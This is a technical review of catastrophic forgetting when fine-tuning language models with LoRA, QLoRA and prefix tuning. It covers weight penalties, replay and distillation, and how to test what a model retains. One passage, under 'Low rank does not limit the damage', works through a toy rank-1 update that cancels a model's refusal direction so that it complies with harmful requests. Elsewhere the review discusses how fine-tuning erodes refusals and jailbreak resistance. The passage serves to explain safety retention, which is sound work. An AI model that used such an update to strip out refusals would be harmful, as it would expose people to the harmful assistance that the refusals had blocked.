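# Preventing forgetting when fine-tuning with adapters: weight penalties, replay and distillation for LoRA, QLoRA and prefix tuning

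## Forgetting, adapters and the classic remedies

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on new examples, usually to give it knowledge or a skill it lacks. It often makes the model worse at things it already did well. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, contains a clear example. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model with about eight billion parameters, on those documents. Accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but the score on IF-eval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 85% to 45%.

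The researchers then tried to teach the model about the company while preserving its instruction following. With 30% ordinary chat data in the training mix, the model scored 79% on IF-eval but only 36% on company questions, and no mixture preserved the original IF-eval score of 85%. They also tried LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. That model learned less about the company and still lost some of its instruction following. A second round of training, in which the original Qwen3-8B scored the new model's answers token by token, came closest to achieving both goals. It brought the model trained on the 70/30 mix to 83% on IF-eval and 41% on company questions.

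The amount of forgetting varies a lot. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), training on clinical guidelines lowered the score on the same test by 4 to 10 points, compared with 40 points for the company documents.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier behavior caused by training on something new. "Behavior" here means anything the model did reliably before, such as a skill, a refusal of harmful requests or an output format. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the finding to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990, who trained small networks on one set of data and then another. The many small weight changes of new learning do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, as Hinton and colleagues had guessed they would a few years earlier. Gradient descent moves each weight in whichever direction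 lowers the new loss. The old loss is not part of that calculation, so nothing opposes a step that raises it. The same network can learn both tasks if the examples are interleaved, so the cause is not a lack of room in the network.

The difficulty in preventing forgetting is the trade-off between stability (how much old performance survives) and plasticity (how well the model learns the new task), which van de Ven and colleagues credit to Grossberg (1982). A model left unchanged forgets nothing, so a retention score means little without the new-task score.

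### LoRA, QLoRA and prefix tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. The common alternative is an adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that sits on top of a frozen model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most widely used kind. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) computes with

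$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is $d_{out} \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d_{in}$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale of the update. The number $r$ is the rank: the update can use at most $r$ independent directions. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA = 0$ and the adapted model begins exactly where the original stood. (The literature often writes $\Delta W = BA$ and leaves the scale factor implicit.)

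*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains per matrix as $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8192 = 131,072 values, or 1/128 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They adapted only the attention matrices, but later users often put an adapter on every linear layer. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training lets the model run at its original speed, and subtracting it again restores the original weights.

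QLoRA is LoRA on a compressed base model. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 distinct values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so its 4-bit NormalFloat format spaces the 16 values to suit that curve, and each block of 64 weights gets its own scale. To compute with a weight matrix, the software expands it to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the output of the adapter, which is always kept in 16 bits. Gradients pass through the frozen weights but update only the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$. This reduced the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on one large GPU. The method is still in use, for example in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), which applies it to predicting what proteins do.

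Prefix tuning adds nothing to the weight matrices. At every layer of a transformer, each token attends to earlier tokens through a "key" and a "value" vector that each of them supplies. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) put a prefix of a few artificial positions in front of the input and trained their keys and values directly, at all layers, so that every real token can attend to them as if they were words. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly. In their experiments on turning data tables into text, the prefix had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model and performed about as well as full fine-tuning.

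All three methods preserve the original weights, but the model's behavior can still change. Users run the model with $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, and although $BA$ has low rank, it can alter every one of the 16.8 million entries in $W_0$. Forgetting therefore remains possible despite the common belief, described in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), that it matters less when so few parameters are trained.

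Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured severe forgetting with QLoRA in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer sentiment questions with code labels, then tested it on 23 older prompts, mostly about following a format, that it had answered correctly before training. Over eight runs, exact-match accuracy on those prompts fell from 100% to 5.43%, even though the frozen weights did not change. Twenty-three prompts is a small test, but accuracy was similarly low (3.65%) on two separate banks of 60. The amount of forgetting depended heavily on the new task. When the labels were ordinary words instead of codes, accuracy after plain QLoRA training was 99.38% on the separate banks and 47.83% on the original prompts.

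### Elastic weight consolidation, replay and distillation

The classic remedies for forgetting come from networks in which every weight trains. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known regularizer among them, that is, a term in the training loss that penalizes moving away from the old model. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network on task A, noted its weights $\theta^*$, and then trained on task B with the loss

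$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and $F_i$ sets the stiffness. It is the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's output distribution reacts to a small change in that weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta^*}$$

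To compute $F_i$, we run the model on inputs $x$ from task A, let it produce outputs $y$, and average the squared gradient of their log-probability with respect to weight $i$. If two weights both move by 0.1, and one has $F_i = 50$ and the other $F_i = 0.5$, the first move adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as the second.

The quadratic form comes from Bayes' rule. The probability distribution $p(\theta|D_A)$ contains everything the task A data imply about good weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it by a Gaussian centered on $\theta^*$ with precision $F_i$ for each weight, and the negative logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic. They treated the weights as independent and assumed that the curvature measured at $\theta^*$ holds some distance away.

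The test tasks were versions of handwritten-digit recognition, each with its own fixed scrambling of the pixels. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Applying the same penalty strength to every weight preserved more of task A but left too little freedom to learn task B properly. EWC, which varies the strength by weight, preserved task A and still learned task B.

EWC requires the weights that learned task A to be the same weights that train on task B. Whoever runs the training must know when the switch happens and still have data from task A at that point to compute $F_i$, though the data can be deleted afterwards. Memory also becomes a problem for large models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* that EWC keeps a frozen copy of the old model and an equally large set of Fisher values, making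 three model-sized arrays when the current model is included.

Replay is simpler: mix examples of the old behavior into the new training data. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{new}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{old}(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ reflects the share of old examples. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) traces the idea to a 1995 paper by Robins. The gradient of the old loss comes from the current weights at each step, so it pushes back as soon as old answers start to go wrong; EWC's stiffness values date from before training began. In the Mistral experiment, Ma and colleagues added 228 presentations of old examples to 2,048 of new ones, and accuracy on the old prompts ended at 97.83% instead of 5.43%. The new task did not suffer (93.80%, against 92.40% without replay). In the milder version with ordinary-word labels, however, replay raised accuracy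 on the original prompts to 100% and lowered it on the separate banks from 99.38% to 90.42%. Old examples do not protect all old behavior equally.

Replay assumes that old examples with acceptable answers are available. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought it impractical for long sequences of tasks, because the store of examples has to grow with the number of tasks.

Distillation trains one model to match another's output probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one. They suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that implement it. The probabilities of wrong answers carry part of that knowledge. For example, a model is far more likely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot. To give such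 small probabilities more influence, Hinton et al. raised the softmax temperature $T$, which flattens the distribution. At $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, turned this into a remedy for forgetting by letting the old version of a network teach the new one. Before training an image classifier on a new task, they ran the new task's images through it and recorded its probabilities $y_o$ for the old categories. They then trained all the weights on

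$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{new} - \lambda_o\sum_i y_o'^{(i)} \log \hat{y}_o'^{(i)}$$

plus ordinary weight decay, where $\hat{y}_o$ is the current network's output for the old categories and the primes mark probabilities at $T = 2$. The second term is a cross-entropy. Up to a constant that training cannot change, it equals the KL divergence from the old distribution $p$ to the new one $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

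which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Order matters. If the old model gives two answers 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, then KL(old‖new) is 0.51 and KL(new‖old) is 0.37. The first order, with the old model in front, goes by the name of forward KL, and the second is reverse KL.

Learning without Forgetting needs only the old network, not the old images or labels. Li and Hoiem warned that images from the new task may sample the old domain poorly, but they found that the method still preserved old performance well. A-LTM's developers tested a nearly identical method in the same period and concluded that the original data is necessary. Li and Hoiem attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a network trained on a large dataset and added small tasks, while A-LTM's developers did the reverse. Fine-tuning a large language model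 looks more like Li and Hoiem's situation.

### What changes when only an adapter trains

EWC in its original form stops working because the old behavior is stored in $W_0$, which is frozen. For each of those weights, $\theta_i - \theta^*_i$ is zero, so the penalty stays at zero however much the outputs change. One can put the penalty on $A$ and $B$ instead, but their starting values are noise and zeros, which no old task has shaped. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) still penalize moving away from those starting values, because the adapter has no effect there. Zheng and colleagues object to treating the two factors separately, since each entry of the update depends on their product.

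EWC and replay both need the old training data, but people who fine-tune an open model usually have only its weights. Thinking Machines had no access to Qwen3's pretraining data, so it used Qwen3-8B's own answers to a public collection of chat prompts. Sliwa and colleagues estimate parameter importance on surrogate data, and *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* replays open web text. All of these substitutes can work, but they give little direct protection to behaviors they never exercise.

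There is also no clear sequence of tasks. The start of the new fine-tune is a clear boundary, and the frozen model at that point (the reference model) is the natural standard for the tuned model. But "task A" is now everything the model learned in pretraining and later training, and nobody has a list of what that includes.

Distillation carries over to adapters best because it needs only the reference model's outputs. *MSSR* (2026) lists extra storage and training computation among the reasons distillation scales badly to language models, and prefers replay, which acts on the data and so combines easily with LoRA. An unmerged adapter avoids much of the extra storage, since disabling it recovers the reference model without a second copy in memory, but the extra computation remains.

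Another part of Li and Hoiem's design does not carry over to language models. Their classifier had separate output layers for the old and new categories, so the old outputs on a new image could stay the same while the new layer learned. A language model has a single distribution over the next token, so training it to match the reference on a question about company documents works against teaching it their contents. The inputs for the comparison, called anchor inputs, therefore have to be mostly ones where the old answer is still wanted.

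### Three places to put a constraint

*RAFT* (2026) sorts current methods into replay, regularization, and restricting which parameters train, with LoRA itself in the last group. For someone who has already chosen an adapter, it is more useful to sort methods by where the constraint acts. A constraint in parameter space limits the weights, as EWC does, or simply the size of $\Delta W$. One in activation space limits the change in the model's internal vectors for a given input, for instance through $\|h_{tuned}(x) - h_{ref}(x)\|^2$. One in output space limits the change in the final probabilities, such as with $\mathrm{KL}(p_{ref}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{tuned}(\cdot|x))$. The last two need anchor inputs $x$ during training. Replay fits with the output constraints, but uses recorded answers instead of the reference model's probabilities.

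These distances can disagree. An update $\Delta W$ changes a layer's output for input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. If every row of $\Delta W$ is orthogonal to $x$, even a very large update leaves that output unchanged, whereas a small update aligned with $x$ changes it, and later layers may amplify the change. Ma and colleagues observed this gap between weights and behavior earlier in their study. They corrected each training step so that, to a first approximation, it could not raise the loss on a sample of old examples. The correction used a stored gradient that they refreshed at intervals. All 8,192 steps that they checked satisfied the constraint, yet the Mistral models kept only about 4% of their old answers. The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, the stored gradient can go out of date, and the sample may not represent the behavior to be preserved.

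Constraining a model's internal features can work better than constraining its outputs, even though the outputs are what users see. *GeRe* (2025) trained all the weights of a model on 15 tasks in a row while replaying general text. Adding a KL term on the outputs helped, but matching internal features helped more with similar overhead.

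## Deciding what must survive and how to test it

The first step is to list the behaviors that users of the tuned model will depend on. A bank that trains a model on its loan rules may need it to keep doing arithmetic, refusing to help with fraud, flagging questions it cannot answer, and returning answers in a format other software can read. Each behavior needs a test, and the team should run every test on the reference model before training starts, because a test that the reference model already fails cannot measure forgetting.

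### A test for each behavior

Public benchmarks cover much of such a list. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks and measured retention in nine categories: code, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal). Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Most of the damage appeared in tests where the model has to write out an answer, including both safety tests, so a suite of only multiple-choice tests would have missed it.

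Honesty is harder to test. TruthfulQA, the factuality benchmark in that suite, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but a model can avoid those and still invent a source. Asking a few dozen questions about products or people that do not exist, and counting the replies that admit ignorance, would test some of what TruthfulQA misses.

Both models should get the same prompts, sampling settings and answer-checking code, and it pays to keep the result for every question. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. If accuracy on 100 questions falls from 80% to 78%, the model may have lost two answers, or it may have lost 12 and gained 10. On multiple-choice tests some of these flips are just guesses that stopped being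 lucky. With $k$ options, the expected share of such flips is

$$F_{chance} = \frac{1-a_{before}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{after}),$$

where $a$ is accuracy. For four options and the scores above, this gives about 1.5 of the 12 lost answers. The formula assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent.

Some of the lost answers are worth reading, because a loss of format needs a different repair than a loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues saw a loss of format in models specialized for code, which answered a factual question and then appended code, making the answer hard to extract.

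### Stability and plasticity

To compare results across tests with different scales, Zheng and colleagues divide each loss by the score it started from. Their formulas are for a sequence of $T$ tasks. Let $A_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, let $M_i$ be the best accuracy on task $i$ at any point before the last task, and let $R_i$ be the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on task $i$ only. The normalized forgetting of task $i$ is $f_i = (M_i - A_{T,i})/M_i$, the share of its best earlier score that the model has lost by the end. Then

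$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} f_i, \qquad \text{Plasticity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{A_{i,i}}{R_i}.$$

With a single new fine-tune, $M_i$ is the reference model's score. If accuracy on an old skill falls from 90% to 81%, normalized forgetting is (90 − 81)/90 = 0.10, and stability on that skill is 0.90. Plasticity is the new-task score divided by the score from training without protection. If plain LoRA reaches 80% on the new task and LoRA with a penalty reaches 76%, plasticity is 76/80 = 0.95.

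Both ratios can make a model look better than it is. If a model scored 70% on the new task before training, and the penalty was so strong that it learned nothing, its plasticity would still be 70/80 = 0.875. Evaluations should therefore report the gain over the reference model alongside the ratio. Stability is also not very sensitive to rare failures. If a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 99% to 98%, its stability is 0.99, but it gives twice as many harmful answers.

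### Averages and the worst-k curve

Stability is an average over old tasks, so improvement on one, counted as negative forgetting, can cancel a loss on another. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found many cases where this hid serious damage. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own good answers. Each model was trained on one domain (navigation, medical questions or visual puzzles). They then compared each tuned model with the original on ten unrelated benchmarks, under identical settings.

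For benchmark $b$, let $\Delta_b$ be the relative change in score, $(s_b^{tuned} - s_b^{ref})/s_b^{ref}$. Sort the changes from worst to best as $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots$. The worst-$k$ score is the mean of the first $k$:

$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Delta_{(j)}.$$

The worst-k curve plots the average change on the $k$ worst benchmarks for every $k$, so it starts at the single worst benchmark and ends at the ordinary average. If five benchmarks change by −60%, −5%, +10%, +15% and +20%, the ordinary average is −4%, which looks harmless, but worst-1 is −60%, worst-2 is −32.5% and worst-3 is about −18%.

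The abstract reports that single benchmarks fell by up to 67% while averages over the suite stayed flat, but those two results come from different runs. In the run with the 67% drop, training on medical questions cut accuracy on a counting test from 82.5% to 26.9%. Every other benchmark fell too, and the average change was about −36%, so the average also showed the damage. The drops hidden by the average were somewhat smaller. In one navigation run, the counting score fell from 82.5% to 49.1%, a relative loss of 40.5%, but gains on mathematics and general visual questions left the average change at +0.4%. Of 68 runs that had learned their new task well enough to compare, 20 lost more than 20% on at least one benchmark even though their average change was better than −5%.

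Watching one benchmark chosen in advance would not have helped much. Seven of the ten benchmarks had the largest drop in at least one run, and the counting test dropped most in only 32% of cases. In one run that combined reinforcement learning with EWC, a document-reading score fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. LoRA did not prevent forgetting either. After LoRA training on the puzzles, the counting score was 44.4%, and the average change was about −11%. Text-only models in the same study forgot far less under reinforcement learning, so these rates should not be applied to ordinary text fine-tuning. In any suite, however, gains on some benchmarks can offset losses on others in the average.

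*InstructReplay* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard. It counts only declines when averaging, so gains cannot offset them, and it also reports the largest single decline. In the five-benchmark example, the average would be a 13% decline.

However, the worst score in a set is partly due to chance. If ten benchmark scores each have a standard error of 3 points before and after training, and nothing has really changed, the worst benchmark will still appear to fall by about 6.5 points on average. Noise also affects the best earlier score $M_i$ in the stability formula when the task sequence is long, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) corrects for this by picking the best checkpoint with half of the samples and scoring it on the other half. The worst benchmark can be picked and scored in the same way.

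### Safety scores depend on capability

A model can appear safe even though fine-tuning has failed, either because it no longer makes sense and so cannot give useful help with a crime, or because it has barely changed and keeps its old refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) therefore measures safety together with accuracy on the new task and the coherence of the model's text.

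The researchers trained four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using two ranks and two choices of layers, for five epochs (passes through the data). Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check. After each epoch, the researchers tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts from several safety benchmarks. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify each response as harmful or not, and a second classifier to detect whether the model had complied with the request. They measured coherence by how predictable the text was to GPT-2, a small older language model.

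Training on datasets with one-word or one-letter answers, such as the multiple-choice science questions in ARC, led some models to answer safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The harmfulness rate it measured for Qwen-4B rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% for the most accurate model trained on ARC. Much of such a rise can come from lost coherence.

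The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. All the prompts were unsafe, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. One of the source benchmarks, XSTest, also has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A retention suite should include them.

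The same study tested SafeLoRA, which projects parts of a finished LoRA update onto directions associated with safety training. The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the percentage of responses to unsafe prompts that Llama Guard classified as harmful. It includes two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the one with the fewest harmful responses and the one with the highest accuracy.

| Model and new task | Before training | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
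|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-8B, science questions | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen-8B, science questions | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

The safest checkpoint in the first row learned almost nothing, with an accuracy of 49.7%, less than four points above the untrained model's. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and still halved the harmful responses. Choosing by safety alone would therefore select the wrong checkpoint. On the Llama models, SafeLoRA usually reduced harmfulness but also lowered accuracy somewhat. It improved both safety and accuracy on Qwen-4B with GSM8K, and worsened both on Qwen-8B with science questions. These results are too mixed to support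 a general conclusion about SafeLoRA, and testing only one model would have been misleading.

### How many prompts a test needs

A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

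Zero failures in 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts with no failures.

Showing that fine-tuning changed the rate of a rare failure is harder still. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to avoid a coding mistake that can leak passwords or keys. Two thousand samples typically contained no such mistake, whether drawn before or after training, so they could not show whether the training helped. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand samples. Few people who train an adapter will draw that many, but they can at least report the upper limit on the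 failure rate instead of "0%".

Ordinary scores need large samples as well. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81% on two independent sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the whole drop could plausibly be chance. With 1,000 questions per set, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces it further.

Refusals also vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and three responses raised the match to 95%. Repeats make each verdict more reliable but don't replace new prompts, because 100 prompts sampled three times still cover only 100 requests.

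### Comparing methods along a curve

Every remedy for forgetting has a setting that trades stability for plasticity. Zheng and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of an EWC penalty on a LoRA update from 10 to $10^{10}$. Small values let the model learn freely but forget more, while large values reduced forgetting but limited learning. On DomainNet, an image-classification benchmark, plain LoRA had a stability of 81.3% and a plasticity of 97.9%. With the penalty at $\lambda = 10^7$, stability rose to 91.5% and plasticity fell to 93.8%. These two results alone cannot show that the penalty is a good method, because plain LoRA might have reached the same scores with gentler training.

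A fair comparison requires running each method at several settings and plotting new-task performance against retention. One method is better if its curve lies above the other's at every level of retention. Adapters have other settings to vary besides the penalty strength. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* traces LoRA's curve by varying the rank, scale $\alpha$ and choice of layers.

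Comparing methods along the whole curve of learning against forgetting can reverse a conclusion drawn from a single point on it. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on math problems. At the learning rate where each method learned the most, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, as earlier work had found. But when they swept the learning rate, full fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining could match what LoRA learned while forgetting less.

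Joshi and colleagues found equally large effects within one method. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and batch size reduced new-task accuracy by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on the old benchmarks. Anyone who tuned for the new task alone would have picked the setting that forgot more. They suggest setting a limit on forgetting and choosing the setting with the largest new-task gain within that limit. The chosen limit can greatly change how methods compare. On bar-exam questions with a limit of 2 points, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and a method that trains on the model's own samples gained 8.6. With a limit of 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning still gained 7.3, but the other method gained 18.5.

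A sweep multiplies the amount of testing. Joshi and colleagues checked whether the size of the weight changes or the training loss could reveal forgetting without extra tests, but neither distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that did not. A smaller test suite worked better. On each of their three new tasks, three benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals led to the same choice of settings as all nine. Such a subset is good enough for choosing among settings when old skills decline together. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, however, some skills collapsed while others did not, which is a reason to test the chosen model on the full suite before anyone uses it, with questions that played no part in the choice.

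## What an adapter protects without any added constraint

A regularizer is worth adding only if it preserves more old behavior than plain LoRA does when both learn the new task equally well. Plain LoRA often forgets less than full fine-tuning, but the difference ranges from large to zero, and in some experiments LoRA forgets more.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using both instruction tuning and continued pretraining. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of math problems, for up to 16 epochs. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw Python code or mathematical web pages. They swept the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and applied LoRA to every layer at ranks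 16, 64 and 256.

GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of Python problems, measured the new skill. Retention was the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The two scores in a table row do not always come from the same checkpoint.

| Training | Best new-task score, full | Best new-task score, LoRA (rank 256) | Old-task average, full | Old-task average, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
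| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Math, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Math, instruction tuning | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

On code, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning, and in instruction tuning the rank-256 adapter also learned as much. On math, LoRA retained barely more than full fine-tuning. Higher ranks learned more and forgot more, so part of the advantage at low rank comes from learning less. Weight decay and attention dropout, two standard regularizers, barely reduced the forgetting of full fine-tuning on code. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which Joshi and colleagues found comparatively stable, and none of it covers refusals or output formats.

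Liu and colleagues swept the learning rate and found that full fine-tuning did better instead, because lowering the rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too. In a GPT-2-small model they pretrained themselves, they also found that for every LoRA checkpoint, full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer produced one that learned at least as much and forgot less.

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also disappeared in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), which compared the two on Qwen2.5-1.5B after nearly equal amounts of learning. On medical exam questions, the model forgot 50.4% of its earlier correct answers with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the figures were 20.1% and 21.4%. Both runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, which caused far more forgetting than the usual AdamW optimizer for the same amount of learning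 in Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments. The absolute amounts of forgetting may therefore be higher than in an ordinary run.

LoRA is still a reasonable default among adapters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods, each at the learning rate that gave the best new-task score, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, LoRA's chosen learning rate was unusually high, and it forgot the most. A simple regularizer can improve on plain LoRA, preserving about 4 percentage points more of the old skill in Sliwa and colleagues' experiments.

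### Low rank does not limit the damage

The smallest possible LoRA update has rank 1. We can write it with two vectors of length 1, $u$ and $v$, and a strength $\sigma$:

$$\Delta W = \sigma\,u v^\top, \qquad \Delta W x = \sigma\,(v^\top x)\,u.$$

Here $v$ determines which inputs the update responds to, $u$ sets the direction in which it shifts the layer's output, and $\sigma$ scales that shift. The rank fixes only the number of such pairs and doesn't limit $\sigma$ or restrict $v$.

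Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the component of one layer's output along $u$ is positive. A harmful request produces a component of 3, and the layer's input $x$ satisfies $v^\top x = 2$. The rank-1 update $-2\,uv^\top$ subtracts 4, which leaves −1, so the model complies. If harmful requests generally have a large component along $v$, this update makes the model comply with all of them, while inputs orthogonal to $v$ produce the same output as before. Refusal in a real model is more complicated, but ordinary LoRA fine-tuning can weaken it too.

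A low-rank update can be more disruptive than a full-rank update of the same total size because it is concentrated in fewer directions. Total size is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. If a 4096 × 4096 update with norm 1 is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each direction has strength 1/64. With the same norm, each direction has strength 1/4 at rank 16, and the single direction at rank 1 has strength 1.

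### New singular directions

This concentration leaves a visible mark on the weights. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces like the one above, ordered by strength. The strengths are its singular values and the directions its singular vectors. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these pieces before and after training. LoRA often added strong directions that resembled none of the original ones, which they named intruder dimensions. Formally, a singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix is an intruder if

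$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of $W_0$ and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. A vector can meet this condition even though the $x_i$ span the whole space: one spread evenly over 4,096 directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. LoRA produced them in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, but not in a rank-2048 adapter trained on math. In a learning-rate sweep on RoBERTa, a small language model, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with new-task accuracy. At the highest learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The correlation with forgetting was weaker in Llama-2-7B, at 0.59.

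To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a Llama model trained on math, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. Intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting.

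Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. If we multiply a finished update by $s$, their formula puts the first intruder in a layer at about

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{(\alpha/r)\,\sigma_1(BA)}.$$

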